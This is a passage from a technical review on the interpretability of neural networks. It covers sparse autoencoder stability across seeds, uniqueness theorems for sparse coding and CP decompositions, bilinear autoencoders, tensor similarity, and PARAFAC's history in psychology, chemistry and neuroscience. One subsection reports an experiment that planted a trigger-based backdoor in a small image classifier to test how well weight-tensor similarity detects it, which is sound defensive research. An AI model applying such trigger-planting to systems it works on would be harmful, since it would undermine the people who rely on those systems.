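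The share of features without a counterpart fell slowly as the number of seeds grew. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more simultaneously active features lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. An older design that penalises the sum of the feature strengths gave more overlap than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths. Features without a counterpart were harder to explain on average, but some had a clear meaning, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single autoencoder would therefore miss some interpretable features that another seed finds.

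Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature of one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature whose direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%, but few features were close to it. Many returned in nearly every run, and a smaller group returned in almost none. The 75% isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because it requires only the decoder directions to match. The models, layers and dictionary sizes also differ.

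A cosine threshold of 0.7 is generous, since it allows an angle of 45 degrees. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures: the average cosine between a feature and its closest counterpart, the share of features for which that cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share for which it exceeds 0.7 and both pairings also agree.

Removing unstable features, the ones that fail to return, also does less damage to the network's performance. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often. Reconstruction and next-word prediction still worsened much less than when they removed the stable ones. Automatically generated explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones, so it seems that many unstable features respond to spelling rather than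 meaning.

*PhysSAE* (2026) covers both repeated decomposition and repeated training in networks that solve differential equations. Autoencoders fitted to the same network agreed poorly, with an average cosine of about 0.35 between matched features. But a measure of how localised the causal effects are remained stable across networks trained from different seeds. A summary measure can therefore be stable across training runs even if the individual features change when the same network is decomposed again.

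### When sparse coding is provably unique

*PhysSAE* attributes the disagreement to the existence of infinitely many overcomplete dictionaries with the same reconstruction and sparsity. This is too strong as a general claim, because sparse coding also has uniqueness theorems, whose main condition is on the k-rank.

Suppose every activation is an exact combination of at most s directions from a dictionary of F directions. If the dictionary is known and its k-rank is at least 2s, the strengths are unique. Two different lists of strengths for the same activation would give a linear dependence among at most 2s directions, which is impossible at that k-rank.

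The dictionary can also be unique. Three directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, have k-rank 2. If only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie on three lines, and any dictionary of three directions that reconstructs them with one active feature must contain the same three lines. If two features are active at a time, the activations fill the plane, and many other sets of three directions reconstruct them equally well.

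In general, let the k-rank be at least 2s, and let the data contain enough varied activations for every possible combination of s features. Any other dictionary of F directions that reconstructs the data exactly, with s active features at a time, then has the same directions up to order and scaling. The proof goes as follows:

1. Activations that use one combination A of s features fill an s-dimensional space. If there are enough of them, s independent ones must use the same combination A′ in the second dictionary, so A and A′ span the same space. Different combinations span different spaces, so this matches the combinations of the two dictionaries one to one.
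2. If A and B share m features, their spaces meet in exactly m dimensions, because any 2s directions are independent. The matching combinations A′ and B′ therefore can't share more than m features. The total overlap over all pairs of combinations is the same in both dictionaries, so A′ and B′ must share exactly m.
3. When A and B share a single feature, their spaces meet in a line. That line is the direction of the shared feature in both dictionaries.

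The autoencoders on GPT-2 had 64 active features at a time. The k-rank must then be at least 128, which random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions easily satisfy. The condition on the data can't be met in practice in this form, because there are about 10¹⁸⁰ ways to choose 64 features from 16,384. Sharper theorems require far fewer combinations, but features must still occur in varied combinations. Real autoencoders also reconstruct activations only approximately, and nobody knows the right number of features in advance. Even where the best dictionary is unique, training may not find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the training objective.

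The theorem also suggests that uniqueness should fail first for features that share a small subspace and often occur together. If ten such features lie in a five-dimensional subspace, other directions in that subspace can replace them. Different seeds would then give the same subspace but not the same individual directions. Similarly, when terms in a tensor decomposition have parallel vectors in one factor, only a shared span is determined.

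Gerasimov and colleagues find a pattern of this kind. In a synthetic model whose known features lie in a low-dimensional subspace, the autoencoders recovered the subspace but not the features. On GPT-2, the unstable directions had an effective dimension of 59–65% of the full space, compared with 80–81% for the stable ones. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one autoencoder worked almost as well on another. But a random direction would, on average, have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace with 60% of all dimensions, so we can infer little from the subspace about which features to expect.

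### Autoencoders with quadratic features

Bilinear autoencoders make it possible to separate the subspace from the features exactly. A feature here is a symmetric matrix W, and its strength on an activation vector x is xᵀWx. The autoencoder doesn't reconstruct x but the matrix of all pairwise products, xxᵀ, as a sum of the features' matrices weighted by their strengths. If E is the matrix that has one flattened feature per row and X is the flattened xxᵀ, the reconstruction is

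X̂ = EᵀE X.

The product P = EᵀE describes everything the autoencoder does to its input. Two autoencoders with products P and P′ have the global similarity

2⟨P, P′⟩ / (‖P‖² + ‖P′‖²),

where ⟨P, P′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Rotating the features among themselves replaces E with QE, for an orthogonal matrix Q, and leaves P unchanged. One can measure the similarity of individual features separately, by pairing them one to one.

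Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, report a global similarity of more than 99% between seeds on one layer of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model. They matched individual features only between autoencoders with different sparsity penalties, and got scores of 0.5 to 0.6. These scores understate how similar the individual features are, because features within an autoencoder overlap and overlap lowers the score. Even an autoencoder matched with itself scored only 0.65 to 0.8.

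*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, from May 2026, extends the comparison to three kinds of features, with 8,192 features per autoencoder:

- *Atomic* features consist of a single rank-one term.
- *Composite* features combine terms from a shared list of 16,384, with about 16 terms per feature on average.
- *Quadratic* features can combine any number of terms from the list.

The autoencoders read activations from Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. The quadratic version reconstructed them best and the atomic version worst. Most composite features needed no more than five dimensions. The sign of one composite feature on the word "in" depends on whether a time or a place follows.

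Individual features agreed by 15–50% between autoencoders that differed only in the sparsity penalty, while global similarity was above 90% for similar penalties. Individual agreement was lower still between different kinds of features, but global similarity remained high. The paper calls the dictionaries disjoint, which is too strong for an agreement of up to 50%. It also presents the result as an answer to how consistent autoencoders are across runs, but the experiments varied the penalty and the kind of feature instead of the seed. Neither paper reports how well individual features match between seeds.

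The stability of P across runs is expected. Without a sparsity penalty or any restriction on the features, the best P is the projection onto the leading principal components of the products in X, which is unique unless singular values coincide at the cutoff. The individual features are subject to the rotation problem, which only the sparsity penalty and the limits on rank counteract.

Dooms and Gauderis argue that the consistency of the whole matters more than that of individual features, because rotating and combining quadratic features produces other quadratic features. That is a good reason to build tools that don't depend on a basis, but it doesn't help an analyst who wants to label feature 190 and find it again in another autoencoder.

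### Comparing whole weight tensors

Tensor similarity applies the same idea to the networks themselves. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues introduced it in May 2026 as a cosine similarity between symmetrised weight tensors. For two bilinear layers with symmetrised tensors S and S′, it is

⟨S, S′⟩ / (‖S‖ ‖S′‖).

The result is 1 exactly when one layer's function is a positive multiple of the other's. The neurons don't need to be matched, because they don't appear in the formula.

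The neurons x₁x₂ and (2x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂) form a layer that computes the same function as the two-neuron layer from the first section. The cosine between the two layers is 0.53 if we compare lists of all their weights, 0.65 if we compare their weight tensors before symmetrisation, and 1 if we compare the symmetrised tensors.

A second version measures how similar the outputs are on random inputs. If the entries of x are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the average inner product of the two layers' outputs is

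2⟨S, S′⟩ + Σᵢ tr(Sᵢ) tr(S′ᵢ),

where tr(Sᵢ) is the sum of the diagonal entries of slice i. Dividing by the corresponding norms gives the Gaussian similarity. For the functions x₁² and x₂², the first version gives 0, since the tensors have no nonzero entry in common. The Gaussian version gives 1/3, because both outputs are always positive or zero. The two versions equal 1 for the same pairs of layers and differ only in how they grade the rest.

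For deep networks, the whole tensor is too large to store, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute the inner product recursively, with a few matrix products per layer. They have to symmetrise each layer separately, because averaging over the order of all inputs at once would destroy the tree structure. As a result, a similarity of 1 still proves that two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, but a lower value no longer proves that they differ.

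Networks A and B from the section on deep networks, for example, agree on every input, but their layer-by-layer similarity is 0.41 for both outputs together and 0 for the second output alone. Network A computes the second output as (x₁² − x₂²)², and network B computes it as (x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)². The similarity for this output is 0 because the matrices of the three squared quadratic forms are orthogonal to one another.

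### Forgetting, modular addition, a backdoor and a language model

In the first experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer bilinear network on photographs of house numbers. They started with the digits 0 to 4 and added one digit per stage. After adding the 9, they trained for another stage on all ten digits as a control, then removed the 9 and finally brought it back. The tensor slices for the class 9 fell into two groups, those from stages with the 9 in the training data and those from stages without it, and slices from different groups were close to orthogonal. The slice from the stage after the removal resembled the slices from before the 9 was first added. Comparing outputs or lists of weights showed the change much less clearly.

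They also trained another network from a different seed and measured how learning the 9 changed its tensor, by subtracting the earlier tensor from the later one. The first network's similarity to this change rose and fell with the presence of the 9 in its own training data. Of the four experiments, this one bears most directly on a second training run. The change that lets a network recognise a 9 was similar enough in both runs that measuring it in one made it possible to detect in the other.

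The second network learned to add two numbers modulo 113. It first memorised the training examples, then later jumped suddenly to perfect accuracy on new ones. Its tensor kept changing after the jump and settled only near the end of training, when the frequencies the network uses for the calculation also settled.

The third experiment planted a backdoor. During further training on house numbers, 10% of the images had a small black diamond in one corner and the label 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of the images with a diamond, and its accuracy on clean test images was 81%. For each measure, the researchers calculated the average similarity among checkpoints on the same side of the change, minus the average similarity between the two sides:

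| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Lists of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, slice for the class 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last measure is the clearest, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity needs no images, but it requires a checkpoint from before the attack. A difference of 0.24 doesn't identify a backdoor, because ordinary further training changes the tensor too.

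The last network was a transformer with two bilinear attention layers, no other hidden layers, and 2.9 million parameters. Over 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed several phases with sharp transitions between them, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The researchers didn't determine what the network learned at each transition.

### What a comparison without parts leaves out

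A slice can show that the output for 9 has changed, but not which neurons or input patterns are responsible. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better at demonstrating that changes can be detected than that they can be attributed to components.

The same similarity value can also result from very different situations. Suppose two layers each consist of 2,048 orthogonal terms of equal size and have a similarity of 0.99. About 20 terms could be completely different and the rest identical, or every term could have turned by about 8 degrees. Someone who wants to reuse labels from one network in the other would have to discard about 20 labels in the first case, but could probably keep them all in the second.

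Tensor similarity also gives weight to inputs that never occur. This helps find backdoors, but it can exaggerate differences that have no effect in practice. In a test of small networks on nine input distributions, the correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of actual outputs exceeded 0.9 for eight of the distributions. It fell to 0.61 for the ninth, where one of the four inputs was always −10, so many weights had no influence on the answer.

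Tensor similarity could still show whether to expect the same terms in two single-layer networks from different seeds, but the value would have to be extremely close to 1. At a similarity of 0.99, the two tensors are 0.14 apart when scaled to length 1. With a condition number of 30, keeping the terms from moving by more than 1% of the tensor's size requires a distance of about 0.0003, or a similarity of 0.9999999.

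## What unique factors have meant in chemistry, psychology and neuroscience

Scientists had been decomposing tensors of measurements for decades before anyone applied the method to trained weights. Their results are useful here because they could sometimes check the terms of a measured tensor against something known independently. In this literature, a factor is one rank-one term, and the numbers in its vectors are called loadings. Much of the early work grew out of a dispute among psychologists over whether factors were real.

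### The dispute over rotation

Factor analysis explains a table of test scores by a few underlying quantities. Because of the rotation problem, the same correlations between tests fit either one general intelligence plus some specific skills or several correlated abilities. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone saw no need to choose between such descriptions. A circle can be described by its centre and radius or equally well by other parameters, and he called the search for a unique set "an illusory hunt for absolutes".

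Harshman (1970), in *Foundations of the PARAFAC Procedure*, quotes this remark and replies that it holds for descriptions but not for explanations. Two sets of factors that fit one table equally well can lead to different predictions about other data. For example, the two accounts of intelligence predict different patterns of impairment from drugs or brain damage.

Thurstone and others rotated factors towards "simple structure", in which each test depends on only a few factors. They defended this by pointing out that the same factors kept reappearing in new studies. Harshman thought this didn't prove that the factors were the true ones. If the true factors don't have simple structure, the rotation will distort them in much the same way every time, so the distorted factors will reappear too. Replication then shows that the factors are related to something real, but they could still differ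 from the true factors by an unknown rotation.

Cattell (1944), in *"Parallel Proportional Profiles" and other Principles for Determining the Choice of Factors*, reviewed seven principles for choosing a rotation and argued that parallel proportional profiles was the most fundamental. It requires two studies in which the same factors operate with different strengths. If a factor is real, all its loadings should change by the same ratio from one study to the other, whereas the loadings of a mixture of factors generally won't. In the terms of the earlier sections, the two studies are slices of a tensor that share the same rank-one terms in different proportions.

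Cattell could carry this out only for orthogonal factors, and a test on real data gave poor results. According to Harshman, a 1954 study tried to recover hunger and thirst as factors by varying food deprivation more in one group of rats and water deprivation more in another. Cattell doubted that proportional profiles gave a meaningful solution, whereas simple structure produced recognisable drives.

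Harshman turned the principle into a model that allows any number of slices and does not require orthogonality. The model is the CP decomposition, and he called his procedure PARAFAC, for "parallel factors". In about 80 tests on artificial data, PARAFAC recovered the factors he had put in whenever the data were varied enough and he asked for the right number. In one case it found ten factors in an 8 by 8 by 8 tensor. Kruskal's theorem, which covers up to 11 terms in that format, came seven years later.

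Harshman distinguished system variation from object variation. Inflation is an example of the first, because it affects many businesses at once, and when it rises, its effects on all of them might grow in proportion. Hostility is an example of the second, because each person has their own, and there is no reason for it to rise and fall in everyone together. The two kinds of variation look the same in a single table, but only system variation produces the rank-one terms that PARAFAC assumes.

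### Mixtures of fluorescent substances

Fluorescence spectroscopy is the strongest case for unique factors, because the model follows from the physics. A fluorescent substance absorbs light at some wavelengths and emits it at others. In a dilute solution, the brightness is roughly the product of three numbers: the concentration of the substance, how strongly it absorbs the incoming wavelength, and how much of its emission falls at the measured wavelength. In a mixture, the substances' contributions add up. Measurements of a set of samples therefore form a tensor indexed by sample, incoming wavelength and emitted wavelength, which is approximately a sum of one rank-one term per substance.

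Suppose two dyes have the following absorption and emission strengths at two wavelengths each:

| | Absorption | Emission |
|---|---|---|
| Dye P | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Dye Q | (1, 2) | (1, 3) |

The first sample contains one unit of each dye, and the second contains three units of P and one of Q. With a row for each incoming wavelength and a column for each emitted one, the measurements are

```
X₁ = ( 7  6 )     X₂ = ( 19  12 )     X₂X₁⁻¹ = ( 3.4  -1.2 )
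     ( 4  7 )          (  8   9 )              ( 0.8   0.6 )
```

The eigenvectors of the last matrix, (3, 1) and (1, 2), are the absorption spectra of the two dyes. The eigenvalues, 3 and 1, are the ratios of each dye's concentrations in the two samples. An SVD of the first sample alone would return orthogonal spectra, so one spectrum in each pair would have to contain negative values, which are physically impossible.

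A chemist can then measure each dye separately and compare its spectrum with the recovered one, or prepare the samples with known concentrations. The model fails for physical reasons when the dyes in a concentrated solution absorb a noticeable part of the light before it gets through the sample, or when scattered light adds a signal that isn't a product of three numbers. Diluting the samples or leaving out the affected wavelengths can help.

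In *PARAFAC*, Harshman and Lundy (1994) report a growing number of applications in chemistry, including work on fluorescent mixtures and plant pigments. These chemists assume that true factors exist and value the method because it can uncover them. So the decomposition separates substances that chemists already have other reasons to believe in.

Harshman and Lundy don't think uniqueness is meaningful by itself. For example, principal components are unique because they are required to be orthogonal, and Harshman and Lundy call that requirement empirically implausible or, at best, arbitrary. They set three conditions for trusting unique factors. The assumptions that make the factors unique should reflect how the causes are expected to act, it should be possible for the data to fail a test of uniqueness, and there should be no other plausible explanation for the result. Data from mixtures of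 dyes can meet all three conditions.

### Vowels and hand movements

Psychological data rarely come with a law like the one for fluorescence. Harshman's example was a 4 by 8 by 11 tensor containing the pitch of the voice and the frequencies of three resonances (formants) for eight vowels spoken by 11 people. Phoneticians already described vowels by three dimensions, worked out by ear and from the positions of the tongue and lips. PARAFAC also gave three factors. Across the vowels, in order, one factor rises, one falls, and the third falls and then rises, and the three theoretical dimensions follow the same pattern. Harshman called this strong evidence that both the dimensions and the factors are real.

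The agreement is interesting, but eight vowels are too few to establish it. Harshman couldn't tell which of two factors was lip rounding and which was the front-to-back position of the tongue, because one is almost a mirror image of the other across the vowels. Their loadings for the speakers are also nearly the same. When each set of loadings is scaled to an average of 1, the two typically differ by only 2% per speaker, while the model's error is around 5% of the data. Separating the factors therefore depends on very small differences. The computation also hadn't converged after 500 seconds on a mainframe.

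Later work gives some support for three factors. *Three acoustically predictable factors underlying vowel tongue shapes* (Nix and Papcun, 1995) applied PARAFAC to X-ray measurements of the tongue for ten English vowels spoken by four people, and also found three factors. The factors were not orthogonal, and the coefficients clustered by vowel. However, these factors describe tongue shapes, so they aren't a direct check on factors of sound.

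Harshman and Lundy's main example comes closer to a controlled test. It uses an earlier experiment in which 24 right-handed students rearranged small blocks in seven tasks. Some tasks were verbal, such as making words, and others were spatial, such as reconstructing a figure. The experimenters counted 19 kinds of movement for each hand, which gives a 38 by 24 by 7 tensor.

The first PARAFAC factor consisted mostly of right-hand movements and was about equally strong in all tasks. The second consisted mostly of left-hand movements, with loadings of about 0.6 for the verbal tasks and between 1.0 and 1.8 for the spatial ones. Harshman and Lundy interpret the factors as the activity of the left and right halves of the brain, each of which mainly controls the opposite hand. The factors match what the experimenters deliberately varied, since they had chosen the tasks to shift work between the two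 halves.

This is better evidence than a plausible label, but nobody measured the brain activity. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees would give one factor for the total activity of both hands and another for the balance between them. Harshman and Lundy reject the rotated factors because they are harder to understand and seem inconsistent with much of what is known about motor control. Harshman had hoped in 1970 to make such appeals to outside knowledge unnecessary. The loss of fit caused by the rotation would be a stronger argument against the rotated factors.

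They usually start by subtracting averages, because proportional changes are only visible if zero means that the factor is absent. Here, doing so emphasised the students' individual habits and made the analysis too complicated, so they used the raw counts instead. This choice affected the factors, and they describe it as usually ill-advised.

### Testing whether factors replicate

One of the two tests of uniqueness that Harshman and Lundy recommend is to run the algorithm from six random starting points. If another solution were at least as easy to reach, all six runs would reach the same solution only about 3% of the time.

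Agreement between runs shows that the algorithm finds one answer for this dataset, but noise can produce a unique answer too. They therefore prefer split-half tests, which decompose two halves of the data separately. For the hand movements, they divided the students at random into four quarters and paired the quarters in two different ways, giving two splits:

| Factors fitted | Variation explained | Factors that returned in both halves |
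|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | The only factor, in both splits |
| 2 | 55.6% | The first in both splits, the second in one |
| 3 | 59.5% | The solution failed in both splits |
| 4 | 62.5% | The solution failed in both splits |

They accept two factors, arguing that even one successful split can't be due to chance alone. The second factor is still less secure than the first, because it replicated in only one of two splits.

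The test is valuable because it can reject factors that improve the fit. A third factor explained another 4% of the variation, and someone looking only at the fit might have kept and labelled it.

### Unique but artificial factors

Harshman built an artificial tensor from three factors, none of which had negative loadings, and fitted only two. A fit with too few factors is still unique if the data are varied enough, but it is wrong. Here, each fitted factor had negative loadings for two of the five simulated people, although no real factor affected anyone negatively. An analyst might easily have invented an explanation for the opposition between these people and the rest.

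Restarting the algorithm can't reveal that the model has too few factors, because every run finds the same wrong ones. Comparing split halves may not reveal it either. Two large random samples of people contain the missing factor in about the same proportions, so it should distort both solutions in the same way. Harshman's objection to simple structure therefore applies to his own method when it uses too few factors.

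When Harshman fitted five factors to data made from four, the solution was no longer unique. The fit typically recovered only two of the true factors intact, and which two depended on the starting point. He suggested choosing the largest number of factors that still gives a unique solution, and also checking whether the last one improves the fit significantly. For the eight vowels, adding the third factor reduced the mean squared error from 7,000 to 2,800.

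Core consistency, a diagnostic that Bro and Kiers published in 2003, tests the form of the model instead. The analyst keeps the fitted factor matrices and calculates the Tucker core that fits the data best with them. If the CP model is right, the core should have ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With r factors, the score is

100 × (1 − Σ(g − t)²/r),

where g runs over the entries of the calculated core and t over those of the ideal one. For two factors, two stray entries of 0.5 lower the score from 100 to 75. Large stray entries suggest that there are too many factors, or that the factors interact in ways that a CP decomposition doesn't allow.

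A high score doesn't show that there are enough factors. A fit with a single factor always scores 100, because its core is one number and the fitting has already set it to 1. The score is also of little use for overcomplete decompositions, which have more factors than dimensions, because many different cores then fit equally well.

If the data have a more complex structure, such as a general Tucker decomposition, PARAFAC can produce the huge, nearly cancelling terms described in the section on small changes. Harshman and Lundy call such solutions degenerate and generally uninterpretable, yet they reliably reappear when the fitting starts from different points. Requiring the factors to be orthogonal or uncorrelated along one index usually prevents them, but the model then fits the data somewhat less closely.

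### Recordings of neurons

Neuroscientists call the CP decomposition tensor component analysis. They record many neurons over repeated trials and arrange the activity in a tensor with indices for neuron, time within the trial, and trial. *Single-Trial Representations of Decision-Related Variables by Decomposed Frontal Corticostriatal Ensemble Activity* explains that each factor consists of a pattern across neurons, a time course, and a strength for each trial. A factor could describe a group of neurons that fires together early in the trial and becomes more active as the animal learns.

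The factors often match something the experimenter can observe. *WormTensor* cites recordings from mice in which tensor decomposition extracted gradual changes in neural activity during learning. In *Dynamic overrepresentation of accumbal cues in food- and opioid-seeking rats*, the method found four groups of neurons in rats that had to press a lever more and more times for each food pellet. The groups resembled those from k-means, a standard clustering method, and the decomposition also showed how their responses changed as the number of presses required increased. However, the agreement with k-means is weaker evidence than a match with a pure spectrum, because both methods used neural activity from the same experiment.

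The additive model is also less well justified for neurons than for dyes. It assumes that a factor has the same time course in every trial and changes only in strength. Suppose a group of neurons fires one burst per trial, at the first time step in trial 1, the second in trial 2 and the third in trial 3. The matrix of times and trials is then the 3 by 3 identity, so a CP decomposition needs three factors to describe a single kind of event. These factors aren't unique, because all three have the same pattern across neurons. A single block term would represent all three bursts.

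Real trials often vary in length. *Low-dimensional encoding of decisions in parietal cortex reflects long-term training history* describes tasks in which the animal could end a trial early by releasing a bar. Common methods would require stretching or compressing such trials to align them, so the paper introduces a tensor model that doesn't need alignment. In *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis*, Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic (2024) argue that one recording can contain different kinds of shared variation, across neurons, trials or time. A fixed set of patterns across neurons may miss some of them, including stereotyped firing sequences and patterns that change slowly over the session.

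## Whether a unique decomposition is an interpretable one

Chemists can compare a unique factor with the measured spectrum of a pure substance. Nobody has a pure sample of a neural network's feature, so anyone who treats the unique terms of a weight tensor as features needs an argument. For a bilinear layer, it goes roughly like this:

1. Only one set of neurons can compute the layer's function.
2. The neurons therefore belong to the function and don't depend on how someone wrote it down.
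3. An explanation of the layer should therefore use the neurons as its units.
4. A person who studies these units will find out what the layer has learned.

Earlier sections gave the conditions for the first claim, which holds for almost all weights up to a certain width. A theorem alone is not enough to establish the other three.

### The case for unique parts

Usevich and colleagues call identifiability critical to interpretability. They also connect it to disentangled representations, in which each hidden unit represents one underlying factor, and to "stitching", in which engineers join parts of separately trained models. In both cases, someone assigns a role to a hidden unit and relies on others finding the same unit.

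Suppose one laboratory reports that a hidden unit in a network detects negation. A second laboratory has a copy that computes the same function in a rotated hidden basis, where that unit doesn't appear. If the decomposition is unique, both laboratories can recover the same unit from their own copies and test the claim. Being able to check claims this way is a good reason to reject explanations that depend on an arbitrary basis, but an explanation that doesn't depend on one may still be a bad one.

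Even the second claim does not follow from the first, because a decomposition is unique only among parts of a given kind. For example, the product x₁x₂ can be written as one bilinear neuron or as a difference of two squares. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalizes this point. It describes an interpretability task by the questions an explanation has to answer, the explanations allowed and the measure of error. The task is identifiable if only one allowed explanation has the lowest average error, apart from harmless symmetries, so identifiability depends on the task as well as the network.

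The choice of products is defensible because a bilinear layer multiplies pairs of weighted sums. This defence rests on the layer's architecture, and the uniqueness of the decomposition does not strengthen it.

### Untrained layers have unique neurons too

The main objection is that generic uniqueness does not depend on training. If a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 neurons has random weights, its function determines every neuron with probability one before training starts. Each of these neurons multiplies two random weighted sums and is unrelated to any task.

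Uniqueness is therefore no evidence of meaning, because a layer that has learned nothing is at least as likely to have a unique decomposition. If anything, uniqueness is slight evidence against meaning, because training seems more likely than chance to produce exceptions to the uniqueness theorems, such as redundant neurons.

A defender can answer that the untrained layer has no meaningful features for any method to find, so a correct account of it would just list its random products. I think this reply successfully defends the first two claims, but it means giving up the fourth.

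 It shows that unique terms describe a layer correctly, which the weights themselves already do.

Meaningless features may be hard to recognise on sight. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model explain each sampled feature, then scored the explanation by how well it helped a model recognise the words that activate the feature. For the largest network, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. A control in which each word got a new random vector every time it appeared scored near chance.

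However, features in the trained network's later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those of the random networks mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues suggest that random weights may simply preserve the sparse structure of the text. A label that fits a feature well can therefore be weak evidence of what the network has learned. The gap between trained and random networks was larger for small models, so the scores are of some use there.

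*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions of a dead salmon that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The paper recommends running every interpretability method on randomised networks as well. Twenty random copies are enough for a simple test, since a trained network that is no different from them would score higher than all twenty only one time in 21. Generic uniqueness can't distinguish the trained network in such a test, because all twenty copies have it too.

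### Spread concepts, short descriptions and missing inputs

Even in a trained layer, the unique terms may be the wrong units. Suppose three neurons compute x₁x₂, x₃x₄ and x₅x₆ and write to independent output directions. The layer's function determines all three. But if (x₁, x₃, x₅) describes one object and (x₂, x₄, x₆) another, the sum of the products measures how similar the objects are. Later layers might use this sum for one task and the separate products for others. Explaining the first task requires the concept of similarity, which no single neuron represents.

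Something similar happened in the house-number classifier of Dooms and colleagues, although its features are spectral directions rather than rank-one terms. For one image of a 3 that looked almost like a 9, the feature with the largest positive effect supported the 9. The network still scored the 3 higher because many features with small negative effects lowered the score of the 9, so no short list of features explains the classification.

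A CP decomposition also uses the fewest possible terms, and the shortest description isn't always the clearest. Take a layer that decides whether two bits are equal. Encode the first bit as a = (1, 0) for zero and (0, 1) for one, and the second bit as b in the same way. The outputs are

y₀ = a₀b₀ + a₁b₁  and  y₁ = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀,

so y₀ is 1 if the bits are equal and y₁ is 1 if they differ. The four products correspond to the four possible cases, which makes the layer easy to understand. But two neurons are enough:

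p = (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁),  q = (a₀ − a₁)(b₀ − b₁),

with y₀ = (p + q)/2 and y₁ = (p − q)/2. Their four input vectors are independent and their output vectors aren't parallel, so no other pair of neurons computes this function. The unique description says that the layer multiplies two signs, which is correct but arguably less clear than the list of cases.

For larger problems, the short description can be better. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 cases, while the shortest decomposition has 113 terms (with complex weights), one for each frequency of a Fourier transform. Researchers also explain networks trained on this task in terms of such frequencies. So the number of terms alone isn't enough to decide which description to prefer.

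The same layer illustrates what happens when some inputs never occur. Replace q with

q′ = (a₀ − a₁ + b₀ − b₁)²,

which is 4 when the bits are equal and 0 when they differ. The outputs y₀ = q′/4 and y₁ = p − q′/4 are then correct for all four pairs of bits. This network adds two signs and squares the result, whereas the original multiplies them. The uniqueness theorem excludes it only because the two networks disagree on inputs such as a = (0.3, 2), which don't encode any bit.

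In general, data can determine a quadratic function only if the products xⱼxₖ are linearly independent across the data. With 512 input variables there are 131,328 such products, so an analyst needs at least that many different data points. Even a huge dataset can't determine the function if some pixels are always black. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, dropping questions can't rule out an explanation that answers all of them exactly, so it can't make a task identifiable.

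### Low rank, data weighting and sparsity

Low rank is a more promising sign of learning than uniqueness. The trained digit classifiers and χ-nets described earlier use a small share of their available directions. By contrast, in a random symmetric matrix with 512 rows, the ten largest eigenvalues account for only about 7% of the sum of squared eigenvalues.

However, Dooms and colleagues trained with noisy inputs and a penalty on large weights, which might lower the rank regardless of what the network learns. A fairer comparison would use a network trained in the same way on shuffled labels. Low rank also determines a subspace but not the directions within it. And it makes redundant neurons likely, in which case the neurons aren't unique.

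To account for missing inputs, one can measure terms with an inner product based on data. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define their similarity measure with a matrix M that determines which directions in weight space count. If M comes from averages over a dataset, the distance between two layers depends on how much their outputs differ on that dataset. The distance between the networks with q and q′ is then zero. Data weighting therefore shows which differences have no effect on the dataset and gives little weight to terms that matter only for absent inputs, but it doesn't restore uniqueness.

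Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue for a measure that doesn't depend on data, because one weighted by ordinary data would give a backdoor almost no weight. They also want claims about a mechanism to hold beyond the training distribution. Weighting by data is still the better choice for explaining everyday behaviour, though not for finding hidden behaviour. A term that is large by one measure and tiny by the other is worth examining.

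Another reply is to require sparsity. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well this works when the true features are known. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random feature directions, with an average of 20 active in each vector, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, one kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, mostly the common ones.

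A sparse description can fit well and still consist of the wrong parts, even when the right parts are sparse. TopK succeeded in the easier setting, which suggests that the training method is part of the problem.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models with some components fixed at, or held near, random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. This is a serious problem for the scores, but it doesn't show that the learned directions are worthless. In the version that matched ordinary autoencoders on interpretability, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to that starting point, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically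 have a cosine of about 0.02.

### Are mechanistic explanations identifiable at all?

The wider debate is about explanations simpler than the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's criteria allow only one such explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when two bits differ. The network was small enough for them to check nearly every candidate explanation.

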